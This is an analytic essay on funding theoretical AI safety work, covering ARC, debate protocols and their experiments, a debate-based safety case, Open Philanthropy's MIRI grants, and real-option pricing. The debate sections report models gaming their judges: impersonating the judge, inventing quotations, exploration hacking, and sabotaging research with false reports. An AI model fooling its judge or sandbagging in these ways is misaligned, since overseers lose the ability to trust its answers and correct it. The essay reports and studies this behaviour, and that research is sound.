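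ARC's mathematics has had fewer users so far. Parulekar and Liu took up the task of estimating rare outputs, and the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson co-wrote a 2025 paper on a version of the no-coincidence principle. Other groups had been developing simpler forms of cumulant propagation for neural networks since at least 1999. ARC extended the method to cumulants of any order and proved how accurate it is in wide random networks. Few others were attempting this for safety reasons, so much of this extension probably would not have happened without ARC, though its practical value is still small.

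### METR

ARC also had a team, ARC Evals, that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. It later became an independent organisation, METR, and is now better known than ARC's theoretical work. ARC's funders appear to have received much more if one counts METR as a product of that theoretical work.

METR should not count as a product of ARC's theoretical research. According to Matolcsi, the two groups' work was completely separate, and they shared an organisation only for convenience. METR gives models tasks and observes what they do, which requires neither heuristic estimators nor a solution to the diamond problem.

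ARC as an organisation deserves some credit for hosting the team when it was new, and perhaps for lending it some credibility. How much depends on how easily the team could have found another host. This credit matters to a donor judging ARC's management or its willingness to support new projects. A donor deciding whether to fund more theory should not count METR in its favour, because another grant for heuristic arguments is unlikely to produce another METR.

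## Debate between AI systems as a provable method of oversight

Before Paul Christiano founded ARC, he helped develop another way to supervise a model that knows more than its supervisors, which is to have a second model argue with it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and both systems learn by playing it many times.

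"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two systems, Alice and Bob, answering a question about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska, and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of passports, because each system has a reason to bring up whatever the other left out.

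The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, training should push both systems towards honesty, and people could later use their answers without holding a debate each time.

### Letting the opponent choose what to check

Debate can also settle questions whose full justification is too long for anyone to read. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,499 prime numbers below a million, when there are really 78,498. The judge can check whether a single number is prime but has no time to check a million of them. So Alice must give a separate count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong, and Bob picks that half. Alice then splits it again. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge has only had to add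 up 20 pairs of counts and check one number.

Alice can't steer the judge away from the error, because Bob chooses where to look. If Alice's total is right, she can give the true count every time, and Bob has no error to point out.

Irving and colleagues described this method's power in terms of *polynomial time*, a rough standard for practical computation. It requires that the work grow no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. A polynomial-time judge who only checks a proposed solution can handle the class NP, which includes problems like sudoku. With debate, the same kind of judge can handle PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Every such problem can be rewritten as a question about a game: does Alice have a first move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a good second move, and so on until an easy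 final check? Two perfect players can answer this by playing the game. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the number of steps the judge needs grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

The PSPACE theorem assumes perfect play, so by the standards set out earlier it is a result about idealised agents. To find the bad half of the range, Bob may have to count the primes in it, which is easy below a million but impossible for numbers with hundreds of digits. Irving and colleagues called the theorem an analogy and said experiments would have to show whether debate works with real models and judges.

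### A flaw that neither side can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes described how debate can fail when the debaters are imperfect. In trials on physics questions, people defending a wrong answer could often construct a long argument with an error that neither side could locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this *obfuscated-arguments problem* with a number that is the product of two huge secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Finding them is so hard that a common form of encryption relies on the difficulty.

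Suppose Alice claims that this number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Both systems know that her claim is false, but neither knows which range contains a factor, so Bob has to guess. If only one of ten choices is right in each of six rounds, Bob will reach the error in about one in a million debates.

Letting Bob win by saying that there must be an error somewhere doesn't help, because he could say the same about a correct argument. Whether the argument is correct or flawed, the judge sees a long list of steps, and almost any step the judge checks looks fine.

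Writing out the entire argument would expose the error, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this is often impossible. A model may reach its answer by a short computation that people can't follow, and an argument in steps they understand would be far too long to produce.

### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, accepted this restriction. In their protocol, Alice writes out the whole argument in steps that people could check, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that one. A person supervising an AI that drafts contracts might read a few sentences of each contract. The honest system needs only polynomial time to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

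People don't always agree, so the 2023 paper also covers steps where a person would say yes only with some probability. Alice states each probability, and the two systems jointly draw a random number to decide how the argument continues, so that neither controls the outcome. If Bob disputes a probability, the judge estimates it from repeated samples. The theorem holds only if small errors in these probabilities have a limited effect on the final answer. The same researchers also proved this theorem in Lean.

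A fixed number of judgements can still be enormous. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the protocol with its constants. Even if an error in the probabilities shifts the final answer by no more than the size of that error, the formula requires tens of millions of samples of the disputed step. A developer would have to use far fewer, and the proof would no longer apply.

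### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

The 2025 protocol, *prover-estimator debate*, again splits a claim into parts, but Bob now only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true, rather than find the error. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and she gets a larger reward the further off it was.

In the example with ten ranges, Bob can give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. If Alice picks a range at random and says that its figure is too low, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, for an average gain of zero. Alice therefore no longer benefits from an error that neither side can locate.

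But the new rules also make it harder for an honest Alice to win. Suppose the number is prime. Bob can claim that exactly one range contains a factor and give each range a 90% chance of containing none. He is completely wrong about the main claim but only ten percentage points off on each range, so Alice gains little by exposing the error.

The protocol therefore requires honest arguments to be *stable*, meaning that small errors about the parts can't cause a large error about the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number, ρ. If each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ × ε of being wrong. An argument that fails if any of its ten parts is wrong has a ρ of 10. But suppose an argument claims that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority,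 so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that if Alice is honest, has a stable argument and knows the right answer for every part, she can guarantee a minimum average reward against any Bob. They also proved that for every dishonest strategy, some Bob can keep Alice's average reward low without needing vastly more computation. At equilibrium, where neither side can gain much by changing strategy, Alice therefore answers nearly all questions correctly. If the only available arguments are unstable, Alice loses even when she tells the truth, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

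The conditions for this result are strict. If ρ is 4 and the argument is five levels deep, the guarantee that 95% of answers are right holds only if all but about one question in 400,000 have a stable argument whose parts Alice can answer.

The first version of the theorem was also wrong because of the way it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and joined the paper as authors. An attempt to prove the theorem in Lean, as with the 2023 result, would probably have exposed the error.

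In October 2026 the three of them and Jonah Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Bob wins immediately if he shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts. Otherwise he picks a part at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that part.

Suppose Alice claims that two-thirds of 99 papers support some conclusion, when fewer than half do. At least a quarter of the papers she cites don't support it, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one of those. Over five levels, Bob would catch the lie about once in 1,000 debates. Checking every part at every level would take more than nine billion checks. If Alice claims that only 50 of the 99 papers agree, Bob objects that the result would reverse if just one of them didn't.

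This protocol works on each question, not only on average, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking for answers. This negative result is informative because it shows that cleverer rules alone won't extend debate to unstable arguments. Researchers will have to assume something about how people judge, or use other methods for those arguments. For mathematical proofs, where one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses only one AI system to verify some computations that involve human judgement.

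### Debates between real models

The first debate experiment, in 2018, used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture, and it recognised 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest program took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. In studies of language models up to 2024, debate helped judges who could not see a text that the debaters could quote from, but it helped much less when the judge could see everything.

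*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigated when debate helps in the second situation. Stronger models solved programming problems or logic puzzles, and weaker models judged the answers, with or without hearing from a critic. In three of five pairs of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100, mainly by stopping it from accepting wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. In the three pairs where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal did not improve the results.

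The 2018 proposal was about training, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested that training at Google DeepMind. A model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash was trained on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the ordinary version of this training, the model learned to fool the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through, it was impersonating the judge or a critic in about 90% of its solutions.

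In the debate version, the model also learned to play a critic, whose reward rose by as much as the solver's fell. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. It also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the two extra points because developers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop if nobody knows the right answers.

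This result depended on a word limit. Without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead the players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution it was criticising.

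Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 human judges in total. People chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical topic, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The first figure was low because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic, and the second is still only slightly better than chance. A weighted vote among several judges reached 65.3%. Hearing from only one system, which might be defending either statement, did not help.

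Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance.

All three 2026 experiments used much simpler games than the games the theorems cover. They show that arguing can help a judge and that models learn to exploit judges, but they don't test whether the newer protocols would prevent that exploitation.

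### A safety case with gaps

Even a perfect protocol would be only part of an argument that an AI is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, sets out the rest. Its example is an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman system for its own research. The system works in a sealed data centre for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back a report. The developers then reset the data centre. The main danger is that the system sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

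The argument has four main claims.

| Claim | Support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The system has learned to play the debate game about as well as it can | Theory: good strategies exist that do not need too much computing. Experiment: further training brings little improvement | A way to show that the system is not holding back |
| A system that plays this well gives few wrong answers | Theory: the theorem about the protocol. Experiment: trials of human judges | Evidence that research questions have stable arguments and that judges do not share serious biases |
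| Its error rate stays low in use | Debate training continues during use | A demonstration that retraining is fast enough |
| A few errors cannot cause a disaster | The sealed data centre and repeated checks on each report | A good estimate of how many bad actions would be enough |

Buhl and colleagues left the space for evidence blank on two points, stability and their "hunch" that the main obstacle to reaching equilibrium is *exploration hacking*, in which a model deliberately avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For instance, it might always withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. They had ideas for detecting this but no reliable method, and they did not think anyone could yet make a strong safety argument from the sketch.

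The theoretical support was also weaker than it looked, because the sketch relied on prover-estimator debate, whose main theorem needed correcting. The newer protocol provides a sounder basis but also requires stable arguments.

Correct answers may not be enough either. Holland and colleagues point out that a debater can often win in several ways and may choose among them for its own purposes. In their mathematical example, the debater biases its stated probabilities, but too little to lose the debate. These biases reveal information the judge never asked for, and the amount can grow with every round. A system could use the same freedom to influence its judge while winning honestly on the question under debate.

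*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this kind of safety case more generally. In established industries, engineers use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI researchers tend to use them to justify a system that already exists. The criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, because it was written before any such system existed and was used to identify missing research.

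### From equilibrium to trained models

Critics doubt that results about equilibrium reveal much about trained models, because training adjusts a model a little at a time and may never reach the equilibrium a theorem describes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) therefore argues that the study of how to oversee more capable AI should centre on learning.

The proof for prover-estimator debate illustrates the difficulty. It shows that a suitable Bob exists by describing how to build one, but nobody can run the procedure because it requires the right answers at every step. Training would have to find Bob some other way. The guaranteed reward for honesty is also only about 1/4,000 of a point in the earlier example, with a ρ of 4 and five levels, which would be easy to lose in the noise of training.

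Defenders can reply that perfect play isn't necessary. Programs that learned Go through self-play became far better than any human without playing perfectly. Li and colleagues argue that their protocol should be easier to train, because each side's best strategy no longer depends on what the other does. Kenton and colleagues also show that training with a critic can help in practice, even in a game with no such theorem.

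These replies make debate worth testing but don't turn the theorems into guarantees about trained models. The theorems seem most useful for ruling out bad games. If lying wins at equilibrium, better training will make models better at lying, and a proof is a cheaper way to learn this than training a model. A game that passes this test can still fail because of the judge, as happened when the critic had no word limit.

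### Who used the work

Other researchers have used several of the agenda's products. Every major debate protocol since 2020 has had to avoid the obfuscated-arguments problem or limit its damage. Carro and colleagues tested panels of judges partly because the AI Security Institute had suggested them. Funders such as Britain's Alignment Project can also use the gaps in the safety case as a list of specific research questions to support.

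Some of the practical work would have happened anyway, because AI companies want better ways to grade answers that no program can check. Li and colleagues note that developers already train models to do mathematics by having one model criticise a proof and another criticise the criticism. The theory has less commercial value, although Google DeepMind employed several of the people who produced it. A grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving supported Jiawei Li, who helped to correct the 2025 theorem and to prove the limit on what any similar protocol can do. Somebody else might have found the error eventually, but the paper's original authors had missed it, and they included two of the field's leading theorists.

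## How funders have judged these agendas

Coefficient Giving, which supported Li's work on debate, was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and published a long explanation of why it was doing so despite "strong reservations" about the research. Few funders have explained so openly how they tried to value theoretical work on AI safety. Over the next four years Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $14 million more.

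### Five results and a hundred hours

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent results and received five, all from agent foundations. Four were written up as papers or drafts, and two of the funder's four technical advisers read each of these. The advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Olah and Amodei later co-founded Anthropic. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and why it might matter.

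The fifth result was logical induction, which later became MIRI's best-known piece of mathematics. MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential, so the outside reviewers never saw it. Only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, after a presentation.

Most reviewers found MIRI's papers technically non-trivial but unimpressive, apart from the one about the HOL4 proof assistant. The advisers compared the papers as a whole to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Most of them also doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for making AI safe. Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers.

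The comparison with a student partly reflects how the funder chose the papers. It had asked for work by newer staff because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. That question makes sense for a funder considering an expansion, but papers by newer staff are weaker evidence of what MIRI as a whole had achieved.

Soares had expected poor reviews. In a discussion about MIRI's 2016 fundraiser, he said he had given one paper an 8% chance of impressing outside reviewers and another a 20% chance. The proof in the first paper had taken less than a week. He saw the achievement as finding that the two papers' approaches were hard to reconcile, which had led to logical induction. MIRI (2016) agreed that most of the criticisms were reasonable but said the reviewers had underrated the papers' value as steps towards something better.

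Gregory Lewis, a critic in the same discussion, replied that if Dewey was unconvinced after 100 hours, MIRI was starting to look "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". He lost a $1,000 bet that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favourable. Lewis was right that a funder cannot rely on work that only its producers can appreciate. But Soares had judged those two papers correctly, although reviewers could hardly have known that from reading them. A funder in this position may learn more by waiting a year to see what comes of a paper than by commissioning another review.

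### The reasons for paying anything

Open Philanthropy gave many reasons for the $500,000, and they involve several different kinds of value.

| Stated reason | Kind of value |
|---|---|
| The negative assessment might be wrong, and few other funders would pay for this work | Neglect, which raises the counterfactual share |
| Logical induction or a new machine-learning agenda might turn out better than the older work | Option value |
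| MIRI would bring more technical people and an unusually pessimistic viewpoint into the field | Field-building |
| MIRI had explained early, and in depth, why an AI's goals might not match people's | Recognition of past work |
| MIRI had inspired other researchers and given early support to two groups that the funder also backed | Interim value, judged from its record |
| MIRI shared the funder's values and could use the money at once | Convenience |
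| MIRI's staff had spent a lot of time on the review, and the funder wanted more of their time later | Payment for help |

A grant that rewards past work cannot affect that work, but it may still encourage other people to take up unpopular problems, as a prize does.

The grant had option value because Open Philanthropy had said what could change its mind. It planned a deeper reassessment after two years, when renewing the grant would probably require impressive results from the machine-learning agenda, a stronger case that the research was relevant, or some other new benefit.

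Open Philanthropy chose the grant size that would best signal its attitude, rather than calculating it from any of this. It thought any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year was defensible. Other donors may have responded to the signal. Four days before the end of its next fundraiser, MIRI had raised $384,000, compared with $955,000 from two fundraisers the year before. Soares wondered whether donors thought Open Philanthropy wanted them to hold back, or would cover MIRI's needs by itself. The fundraiser reached $589,248, and later gifts made up the rest of its $750,000 target. But if some donors gave less because of the grant, it added less than $500,000 to MIRI's research funding.

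### Dewey's 10%

In 2017, Dewey gave his own view of the part of agent foundations that seeks complete mathematical descriptions of good reasoning, which includes logical induction and decision theory but not corrigibility. The best case he could make for it was that designers who don't understand how a sufficiently capable AI should reason will make mistakes, and that even minor mistakes could be catastrophic because people may be unable to correct the AI. In this argument, basic science might provide the missing understanding, as it has in other fields.

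Dewey agreed with much of this, but he thought there was only about a 25% chance that such descriptions would apply to the first advanced AI systems. Solomonoff's theory of prediction was already a complete description of this kind, but Dewey knew of nobody who had used one to design or repair a practical AI. The work also had few advocates among AI researchers, including those who cared about safety. He concluded that if the research matured and people did little other safety research, it would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping them build aligned AI.

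He then took the other research into account. He thought training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve was more promising, since a very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people endorsed. If that worked, MIRI's theory would add little, so he lowered his estimate to about 10%.

Dewey also gave a reason to doubt part of his own argument. He believed that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, but few philosophers had taken it up. Perhaps this was because MIRI was outside academia and wrote in an unfamiliar style, and AI researchers might be ignoring its other work for the same reason. He thought this was unlikely to be the main explanation, because a few philosophers who had examined the decision theory closely thought highly of it, whereas the technical advisers had examined the other work closely and were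 mostly unconvinced. AI researchers had also shown interest in other problems that MIRI raised, such as corrigibility.

Dewey's 10% is the chance that the research would help if it matured in time. He did not estimate how likely it was that it would. If that chance were one in five, the overall chance that the research would help would be 2%.

Dewey still wanted some of this work to be funded, partly because it was neglected. If it did turn out to matter, few others would have paid for it. He also wanted enough research to continue for people to learn whether it applied to advanced AI and whether it was more important than it seemed. His case for funding it was mainly an argument from option value. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for this and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow. Field-building now counted against MIRI, because other kinds of safety research attracted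 more AI researchers.

Soares called Dewey's account a decent summary, but he was most worried about early design choices that look small and are hard to undo. The designers of the C programming language made such a choice in the early 1970s when they marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which still causes security flaws. Soares also thought Dewey was looking for the wrong kind of precedent, because people rarely build an AI directly from a theory of ideal reasoning, but ideas from Bayes, Turing and Shannon help them choose the right tools and see whether they are making progress.

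Dewey asked for an example of a specific failure that one of MIRI's topics would prevent. MIRI answered that there usually wasn't a simple match, because a better basic understanding should help with many failures at once. That may be true of basic science, but it makes a programme hard to fund in stages, because the funder has few intermediate results to look for.

### One strong review

In October 2017, sooner than planned, Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI with $3.75 million over three years, meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and regarded as outstanding in the field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's work. It had also made more grants in the area by then, so it worried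 less that a large one would look like an endorsement. On balance, its advisers' views still left it sceptical.

There is a good case for this decision. Open Philanthropy had said in 2016 that it would remain unsure about logical induction until it could review a written version, so it was responding to a milestone it had named in advance. It also concluded only that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

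How much one review should count depends on how many people the funder asked. Suppose the funder thought there was a 10% chance that the work was extremely valuable, and that a reviewer of this calibre would be enthusiastic about 60% of extremely valuable work and 20% of lesser work. One enthusiastic review would raise the chance from 10% to 25%. But if the funder had asked five such reviewers and only one was enthusiastic, the chance would fall to about 2%. Open Philanthropy did not say how many comparable researchers had read the paper.

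The review showed that MIRI could produce mathematics that a leading researcher admired. It was weaker evidence that such mathematics would apply to real AI systems, which had been the funder's larger doubt.

A larger grant therefore seems justified, but three years was a long commitment to base mainly on one reviewer's opinion. Two or three more reviews of the same paper would have cost very little compared with $3.75 million. The money was also for general support, and MIRI was by then turning to newer, engineering-heavy research, so much of the grant probably paid for work other than the research that had earned it.

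### Bigger grants and an unclear end

| Year | Grant to MIRI | Length | Main basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | A detailed review, and the signal that the amount would send |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | One strong review, and less concern about the signal |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | The combined judgements of a committee |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | The combined judgements of the same committee |

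Open Philanthropy also gave $150,000 for a MIRI project that helped programmers move into AI safety. MIRI (2020) reported that $1.46 million of the 2020 grant came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. The 2020 grant and the rest of the 2019 grant would together give MIRI $4.38 million a year, or about 60% of its expected budget.

That was almost nine times the amount in 2016, yet Open Philanthropy said it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. The committee may have had private evidence, but there was less public evidence because MIRI had begun to keep its research private by default. A funder that pays partly to learn whether research is valuable loses much of the benefit if it can't see the results.

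The 2020 grant, which ran until roughly 2022, seems to have been the last. It is not clear that the funder ever decided to stop. MIRI (2024) says it began scaling back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and had enough money not to need a fundraiser. The researchers seem to have lost confidence in the work before their largest backer withdrew.

In early 2026, Moskovitz donated $10 million to MIRI, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). MIRI had already turned to policy and communications, so the donation was not a late endorsement of its theoretical research.

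### A forecast about deep learning

The 2016 advisers strongly agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to *transformative AI* within 20 years. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

Ten of those years have passed. Every leading AI system is now built with deep learning, and such systems can prove open conjectures and verify widely used software. Their effect on the world may not yet match the industrial revolution's, but the forecast runs until 2036.

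The advisers' doubts about usefulness have held up so far. No leading developer is known to rely on MIRI's theorems to make its models safe. MIRI itself concluded that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". In a discussion of MIRI's (2025) fundraiser, one of its employees was more positive, calling agent foundations "a slam dunk at the time" because its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee also said that a separate research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

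The early grants could still have been sensible. In 2016 MIRI cited Open Philanthropy's view that smarter-than-human AI might be 15 years away or 150. Anyone who believed that had to take seriously the possibility that theory would have time to mature. But rapid progress in deep learning made that less likely, so by the advisers' reasoning it should have reduced the value of agent foundations. Open Philanthropy's payments to MIRI rose over the same period. The committee may have been paying for MIRI's newer research or for its people, but neither reason appears in the short public explanations.

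### Sixty projects at once

Britain's Alignment Project spreads its money much more widely. The AI Security Institute (AISI) launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the total later reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

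In the first stage of its Alignment Project, UK AISI judged every application on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the ability of the team. The timetable in *The Alignment Project* (2025) allowed one week for this stage, then four weeks for shortlisted applicants to improve their proposals with a research sponsor. Expert reviewers and a moderation board would then assess the proposals.

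The average grant was about £450,000, similar in size to Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI. If one person had spent 100 hours on each of the 800 applications, as Dewey did on MIRI, the work would have taken more than 40 years, so AISI had to rely more on quick judgements and on funding many projects. Its criteria may also favour different research. In 2014 agent foundations would probably have done well on innovation, but poorly on actionability.

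UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* gives the programme two aims: to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and to design systems that do not try. The funded projects include a good deal of theory. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to questions about AI, including what a system should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on a training method whose outcomes should follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers predict what kind of model they will get. LawZero is building part of Bengio's Scientist AI, with one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. None of the three projects promises a strong guarantee, though the Stanford work could contribute to one.

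OpenAI's reason for contributing resembles an option-value argument. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that outside foundational work matters most if today's dominant methods fail to scale, and so should be "uncorrelated" with them. Funding a portfolio of projects suits this aim because one success could matter more than many failures.

AISI has not yet reported any results, which is unsurprising because it was due to decide the grants in late 2025. A larger concern is that projects that do well may not get further funding. AISI originally expected to open a second round in summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely this year, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. Small grants to many projects have much less option value if nobody can expand the best of them.

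### Theory with a $160 million budget

Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented AI safety via debate and was AISI's chief scientist, has also left the Alignment Project. He and other members of the team that ran it founded a nonprofit called Resolution with researchers from Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving in July 2026. Coefficient's chief executive called it the funder's biggest grant for technical AI safety, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The grant is more than ten times the total the same funder gave MIRI from 2016 to 2020.

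Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to automate much of its research. It expects theory to make automation more useful, because a proof can show which ideas are worth pursuing when the alternative is a long series of experiments. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution says it aims for higher confidence that AI is aligned or, failing that, evidence of why alignment is hard.

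Coefficient committed $108 million and made the other $52 million conditional on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. These conditions stop Coefficient from giving Resolution more money than it can use, but they do not depend on what the research finds. Resolution could meet them by growing quickly even if its main ideas were failing. Coefficient can still refuse a second grant, but only after it has spent most of the money.

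Other public money for theory is smaller. ARIA's £59 million for Safeguarded AI covers much more than theory, though ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* also advertises small grants for mathematical AI safety research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another philanthropic funder, gave MIRI $1.6 million in matching funds, but these funds mostly support advocacy and governance.

This leaves a lot of theoretical work dependent on Coefficient, which is Resolution's only funder for now. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient's next wave of funding depends on two AI companies going public. If those listings are late or disappointing, Coefficient may be unable to expand a theoretical programme even if it produces good results.

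## How to price a research agenda that can be stopped early

A funder that can stop a research programme halfway can sensibly start some programmes that it would refuse if it had to pay the whole cost up front. Economists call the right to stop a project a *real option* because it resembles a financial option, which lets its owner buy a share at a fixed price but does not oblige her to.

### Choosing after learning

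The idea comes partly from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions that nobody can undo, such as building on wild land. If the owner waits a year, she may learn that the wild land is worth more than she thought, and if it isn't, she can still build.

The value of being able to choose later is

option value = E[max(build, preserve)] − max(E[build], E[preserve])

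E[…] stands for the average over everything that might happen. The first term is the average result if the owner learns the facts and then picks the better use. The second is the average result if she picks now, knowing only the averages. The first is never smaller than the second, because she can always ignore what she learns.

In their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, Dixit and Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies, such as one deciding whether to build a factory now or wait to see if the price of its product rises. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the two theories use the same formula. According to the OECD, this kind of value requires uncertainty, a decision that is hard to reverse, and a chance to learn.

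### A £1 million first stage

Suppose a research agenda has a first stage costing £1m, followed by a second stage costing £20m that can't start until the first is done. The funder values success at £150m and thinks there is a 10% chance that the agenda is viable, meaning that the second stage would succeed.

If the funder has to commit to both stages at the start, it should refuse, because on average it would lose £6m:

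0.1 × 150 − 21 = −6

Now suppose the first stage ends with a test that always shows whether the agenda is viable. The funder pays for the second stage only if the test is passed, which happens one time in ten:

0.1 × (150 − 20) − 1 = 12

The same grant is now worth £12m because the funder no longer spends £20m on the agenda when it is going to fail. The agenda is no more likely to succeed than before.

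Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose 80% of viable agendas pass, and so do 20% of unviable ones. Of 100 agendas like this one, ten are viable and eight of those pass, along with 18 of the 90 unviable ones. The funder pays £100m for 100 first stages and £520m for 26 second stages, and gets eight successes worth £1,200m in total. That leaves £580m, or £5.8m for each agenda it started.

The right to stop is also worth £5.8m here, because a funder that could not stop would refuse the grant and lose nothing. Measuring from the £6m loss instead would wrongly give £11.8m.

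If the test is uninformative, the right to stop is worth nothing. Suppose viable and unviable agendas each pass half the time. An agenda that passes still has only a 10% chance of being viable, and the second stage is worth funding only if that chance is above 20/150, or about 13%. The funder should therefore stop whatever the result, and it has lost its £1m.

*Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) gives a rule for projects that a funder can review continuously. It assumes that the final benefit follows a bell curve and that uncertainty about it shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost. If the standard deviation of the benefit is more than about 1.25 times the remaining cost, the next step is worth paying for even when the expected benefit is zero. The more uncertain the benefit, the more a funder gains from being able to quit.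 This holds only if the work keeps producing information, so uncertainty alone is not a reason to fund a project.

### By-products and deadlines

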